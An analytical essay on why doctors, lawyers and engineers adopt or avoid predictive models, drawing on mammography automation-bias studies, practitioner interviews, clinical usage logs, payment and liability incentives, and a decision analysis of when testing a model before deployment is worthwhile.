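Some of the evidence on automation bias comes from early mammography software, which marked suspicious areas on a film for the doctor to check. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes a 2004 trial in which 20 breast screening specialists read films with the software's marks and a different group read the same films without them. The specialists with the marks identified barely half of the cancers, while the others caught 68%. The gap was largest for cancers the software had failed to mark. Many doctors apparently took the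 absence of a mark to mean the film was clean.

The effect on patients depends on how often the software is right. Let *c* be the share of cancers that it marks, *g* the share of marked cancers that doctors catch, and *l* the share of unmarked cancers that they catch. Then

$$\text{share of cancers caught}=c\,g+(1-c)\,l$$

Suppose doctors catch 68% of cancers unaided, 75% of those the software marks and 45% of those it doesn't mark.

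| Share of cancers the software marks | Caught with the software | Caught without it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72% | 68% |
| 77% | 68% | 68% |
| 70% | 66% | 68% |
| 50% | 60% | 68% |

The doctors do as well with the software as without it when it marks about 77% of cancers. A product that marks 90% at the developer's hospital and 70% at a new one would help doctors at the first and harm patients at the second, even though a doctor checks every film at both. Human review is therefore not a complete safeguard against a drop in performance, and a hospital needs to measure how well doctors do with the model as well as how well the model does alone.

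Works in Progress also cites a 2011 review in which clinicians given incorrect guidance were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than those given none. If clinicians would be wrong in 20% of cases without guidance, the incorrect guidance would raise that to about 25%. At that rate, most would still reach the right answer, so they wouldn't have stopped thinking for themselves.

These studies are old, and the software was much cruder than current systems. The two groups in the 2004 trial were also made up of different people. Doctors may behave differently with real patients. Works in Progress describes a study of 27 mammographers whose accuracy on a standard set of test films had almost no correlation with their accuracy in their own clinics. The article argues that doctors defer to software more in the clinic than in the laboratory. If so, the laboratory results would understate the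 problem.

People can become too sceptical of a model's alerts and still trust it too much when it gives none, because false alarms are much easier to notice than missed cases. For example, a nurse at Michigan could have learned to ignore alerts from the original Epic sepsis model and still been reassured by a low score, although the study there didn't measure this.

### What practitioners say about their reasons

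Yu and Talwalkar describe interviews with 16 people in the United States who worked in medicine, law, journalism, and public health or welfare. Many had doubts about the models. Several mentioned that models invent facts, and others said that a model's mistakes are harder to find and explain than a person's. A legal expert pointed out that a defence lawyer can cross-examine a probation officer, but not a risk score, about a defendant's risk of reoffending.

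Other reasons had more to do with the interviewees' jobs. Doctors wanted to know who would be liable for a mistake. One objected to being told what to do by an algorithm "unless they're going to take the liability away". Interviewees also mentioned tools that didn't fit into their usual work, and some trusted their own experience more. Several preferred chatbots to tools that give a single recommendation, because they could ask follow-up questions, as they would of a colleague.

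People were more comfortable when they could check an answer quickly. One public health worker was happy to use a chatbot for spreadsheet formulas, because a wrong formula wouldn't work. As with the software patches described earlier, a model's work has to be quick to check. A doctor who asks for a summary of a long medical record has to read the whole record to be sure nothing is missing.

Bad experiences didn't always put people off permanently. The same health worker had asked a model for vaccine analogies for different communities, and it suggested football for Latino readers and a bulletproof vest for Black readers. When the worker tried again later, the model no longer did this. Interviewees in all four fields said opinions of AI had improved as people used it more. That seems to conflict with Dietvorst's results, but the models they used were also improving, whereas Dietvorst's model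 stayed the same.

The interviews are better for finding possible reasons than for estimating how common each one is. The researchers approached 58 people, some found through published articles about AI, and 16 agreed to take part. Five were mainly researchers who had worked with practitioners. Only two were from law, so the comparisons between fields depend on very few people.

In *Five essential features for adoption of clinical risk prediction tools*, Khan, Bolas and Mahmud (2025) asked 22 clinicians about the VOCAL-Penn score, an online calculator that estimates the risk of surgery for patients with cirrhosis, or severe scarring of the liver. The calculator has more than 15,000 users a year. One clinician said that seeing it validated in other health systems had increased their confidence in it. Another wanted more validation in women, because the developers had used data from military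 veterans, most of whom are men.

The clinicians wanted convenience as well as accuracy. They liked that they could find the calculator with a quick search and get a result in under a minute, and some used it on their phones. One took a screenshot of a patient's result and sent it straight to the surgeon.

Khan and colleagues' comparison of VOCAL-Penn with other tools suggests that convenience matters a lot. Two older liver scores, MELD-Na and Child–Turcotte–Pugh, are built into medical record systems and widely available apps. Doctors also use them to predict the risk of surgery, although neither was designed for this and VOCAL-Penn is more accurate. Only nine of the 22 clinicians interviewed used VOCAL-Penn regularly. The interviewers worked at the University of Pennsylvania, which the score is partly named after, so some clinicians may have been polite about it.

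Software engineers gave similar answers. For *From Technical Excellence to Practical Adoption*, Shahedi, Khouzam and colleagues (2025) spent a year with the telecommunications company Ericsson building a tool that analyses detailed records of a computer system's activity. They then surveyed 40 people from several organisations about what affects whether they adopt such tools.

| Factor | Share who chose it |
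|---|---|
| Quality and trust in results | 77.5% |
| Learning curve and expertise required | 75.0% |
| Integration with existing tools | 55.0% |
| Documentation and support | 42.5% |

The top two rows differ by one person, 31 compared with 30. The shares add up to 250%, so respondents could evidently choose several factors, and the 77.5% who chose quality and trust did not necessarily rank it first. Ten of the 40 were students or academic researchers. All 40 rated four of the tool's features as important, which suggests they rated generously. The 85% who said they were likely to try the tool may have been generous too.

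### What practitioners do with the models they have

People don't always know why they avoid a tool, and some reasons are easier to admit than others. A doctor who worries about losing income to software might tell an interviewer about patient safety instead. Usage records avoid this problem but often leave the reasons unclear.

In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) studied a language model built into the medical records system of an academic medical centre. Between September 2025 and April 2026, staff used it 74,729 times, or about 335 times a day. They could click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after each answer, and Unell and colleagues counted a thumbs-down as a rejection. In the final 19 weeks, staff rejected 168 of the 427 rated answers in the analysis, or 39%.

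That figure can't be treated as a rejection rate for all answers, because staff rated only 1.6% of interactions. If they were satisfied with every answer they didn't rate, the true rejection rate would be about 0.6%. If they were as dissatisfied with unrated answers as with rated ones, it would be 39%. The figure can't be treated as an error rate either, because people may reject a correct answer that is too long or leaves out something they wanted.

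Different professions gave very different ratings. In cardiology, physicians rejected nine of the ten answers they rated, while nurse practitioners rejected one of 40. One physician called a response "the worst example I've seen of false information being presented". Another complained that a summary omitted a patient's pacemaker and previous stents. Unell and colleagues suggest that physicians need more specific detail, while a general summary is often enough for nurse practitioners. The physicians might also have asked harder questions or noticed more errors. The ten ratings may come from only a few people, so one dissatisfied physician could have strongly affected the figure.

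Works in Progress reports a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used AI at all in their practice. Use has probably grown since, but that figure includes radiologists who consult a single model for a small share of their scans. In a 2025 survey, only 19% of respondents who had started testing or using AI in radiology reported a high degree of success. By then, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared more than 700 radiology models.

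Practitioners made little use of statistical tools long before deep learning. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2009 survey of 183 clinical psychologists in which only 31% used algorithms to make predictions, despite decades of evidence that algorithms tend to beat human judgement. Those psychologists can't have been reacting to problems specific to deep networks.

### Failures and the rival explanations

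Early mammography software spread quickly despite poor results, which suggests that failures are not the main reason for slow adoption. US regulators approved the software in 1998, and from 2001 Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older Americans, paid radiologists $7 more for each screening mammogram read with it. A practice that used it to read 5,000 Medicare mammograms a year would have earned an extra $35,000 annually. Works in Progress reports that by 2010, doctors were using the software on about 74% of US mammograms.

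Researchers who studied 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002 found that the seven clinics that introduced the software did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. Several other large studies had similar results, but Medicare did not stop paying extra for the software's use until 2018. Money was probably not the only reason the software was popular, since early trials had suggested that it helped radiologists find more cancers. But clinics paid for each use had little reason to stop using it when later results were worse.

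Hundreds of hospitals adopted the original Epic sepsis model before anyone had independently validated it. Epic already supplied their medical record software, which probably made its model easier to adopt than a more accurate one from another company. Many hospitals kept the model for years after the Michigan study, although their nurses and doctors may have been more sceptical than their managers.

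Liability better explains the slow spread of models that work without a doctor. Some US malpractice insurers cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and one offers a clause called an "Absolute AI Exclusion". A hospital with such a policy can't easily let a model issue reports without a physician's review, however accurate the model is. These exclusions don't explain why many radiologists also avoid models that only assist them. But doctors remain responsible when they use a model's help, so they may still worry about having to explain in court why they followed or overruled the model.

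Liability alone doesn't seem to determine whether practitioners adopt AI. Yu and Talwalkar found that lawyers use AI to search for relevant documents, even though missing one can have serious legal consequences. Doctors face similar risks but seldom use AI to search patients' records. Lawyers may find it easier to check a document that the software retrieves, and their clients benefit from lower bills. This comparison is only suggestive because it draws on so few interviewees.

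Many radiology models also save too little work to be worth using. Most perform a single task on a single type of scan. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of US scans. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. If software halved that time, it would save 18% of their total working time, minus the time spent opening the software and checking its results. In the Thai clinics described earlier, an accurate network even added to nurses' work.

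It is harder to test whether professionals reject models to protect their own jobs. In the US, radiologists' average income rose by 48% between 2015 and 2025 and vacancy rates reached a record high, so those who adopted AI had little to fear in the short term. Self-interest can also encourage adoption, as it may have with the $7 payment. Some law firms encourage lawyers to use software that shortens searches so that the firm can take on more clients, even though charging by the hour might give lawyers a reason to avoid it.

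The experiments are good evidence that seeing a model make mistakes can make people less willing to use it, but they don't show that mistakes are the main reason whole professions adopt models slowly. Payment, insurance and the supplier of the existing software seem to strongly influence which models an organisation installs. Mistakes probably matter more after installation, when a nurse or doctor sees the output every day and is free to ignore it. A hospital could test this by giving randomly chosen departments a detailed report of the model's errors at that hospital, then comparing how often those departments and the others used the model.

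### When it is reasonable to wait

Avoiding a model is a mistake only if the model would have done better. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) describe a softer form of algorithm aversion, in which people prefer a human without clear evidence about who performs better. Dietvorst's participants could compare the model with a person on the same task. A doctor who has only a vendor's held-out test score can't make that comparison, so their hesitation may be reasonable.

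A hospital can weigh the harm from waiting against the harm from adopting a bad model. Suppose a model prevents 20 units of harm a year if it works locally and causes 30 if it doesn't, and the hospital plans to use it for three years. A six-month test would show whether it works, but nobody would benefit from the model during the test.

| Decision | Net benefit if the model works | Net benefit if it doesn't |
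|---|---|---|
| Adopt now without monitoring | 60 | −90 |
| Adopt now and withdraw after six months if it fails | 60 | −15 |
| Test for six months, then decide | 50 | 0 |

If a hospital doesn't monitor a model after deployment, adopting it immediately is better than testing it first only if the model has more than a 90% chance of working. The threshold falls to 60% if the hospital monitors the model and reliably withdraws it after six months of poor results. Good monitoring therefore makes it reasonable to adopt a model on weaker evidence.

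In the review of radiology algorithms described earlier, about a quarter lost at least 0.10 in AUROC on external data. If a loss of that size counts as failure, a hospital with no other information might put the chance of success at about 75%. At those odds, it should test an algorithm before using it, unless it is confident it would notice a failure and act on it. There is even less reason to skip the test if the hospital can run it on old records in a few weeks.

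Waiting for perfect evidence also has drawbacks. A Swedish region that held off on AI-supported mammography until researchers had shown that it reduces deaths could wait many years. Meanwhile, it would go without the 44% reduction in radiologists' reading workload that the MASAI trial found, so its patients might wait longer for other scans.

The hospital has already chosen the model, but a nurse who gets an alert at two in the morning has to decide how to treat a particular patient. Looking at the patient may take two minutes, so it can be worth doing even if the alert has only a 13% chance of being right, but that chance would be too low to justify starting a risky treatment.

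### What changes practitioners' decisions

The best experimental evidence concerns control over the output. Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned people to different rules and measured their choices when money was at stake. Shahedi and colleagues similarly found that 67.5% of software professionals preferred partly automated analysis that they could control, compared with 20% who preferred full automation. A hospital could let doctors overrule a model and record their reasons, which would also help the hospital find errors. It would need to check whether the doctors' changes improve on the model's answers, because people's adjustments to forecasts often don't make them more accurate.

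The evidence for local validation is weaker. Khan and colleagues' interviewees said that external validation increased their confidence, but the researchers didn't measure whether the interviewees used the score more often afterwards. Local validation should also sometimes reduce adoption, since it is partly meant to stop a hospital from adopting a model that doesn't work there. Kelly (2026) argues in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* that explanations encourage clinicians to try a model, while validation determines whether an organisation deploys it. That may be how organisations should decide, but the hospitals that installed the first Epic model didn't wait for independent validation.

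Developers can also state a model's limits in advance. Dietvorst's later experiment doesn't show whether this helps, because the researchers told every participant that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some products enforce their limits automatically. IDx-DR, an eye-screening system that US regulators allow to work without a doctor, accepts only adults with no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. If a photograph is too poor to assess, the system gives no result and refers the patient to a specialist.

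Warning users about individual answers from a language model is harder. Unell and colleagues trained a simple model to predict which answers staff would reject, using the question, the person's profession and department, and which language model would respond. Its AUROC was 0.719. When they set the threshold to catch 99% of rejections, it flagged 415 of 427 answers, so staff would soon learn to ignore the warnings. With a much stricter threshold, it flagged 25 answers, 22 of which staff had rejected. Those warnings are accurate enough to be useful, but they caught only 13% of all rejections.

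Kelly proposes a written agreement in which the developer makes specific promises about a model's reliability, the patients it suits and its behaviour on unfamiliar cases. The hospital's governance team and a clinical safety officer would check these promises every year and after each update. If the model's predicted probabilities no longer matched outcomes as well as they had at launch, the hospital would have to investigate, recalibrate, retrain or suspend the model. Many of the measures have no accepted threshold, so each hospital would need to agree beforehand with the vendor how large a change counts as a breach.

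The proposal assigns people to check the model, but Kelly says it doesn't define legal liability, so it wouldn't satisfy the doctor who wanted someone else to accept the risk. The maker of IDx-DR goes further by promising to compensate clinics for damages caused by the system's errors if they followed the approved conditions of use. Some legal software companies offer similar protection, but one of Yu and Talwalkar's interviewees pointed out that a lawyer is still solely responsible to the client. Compensation can cover a firm's financial losses, but it doesn't protect the lawyer's reputation or licence.
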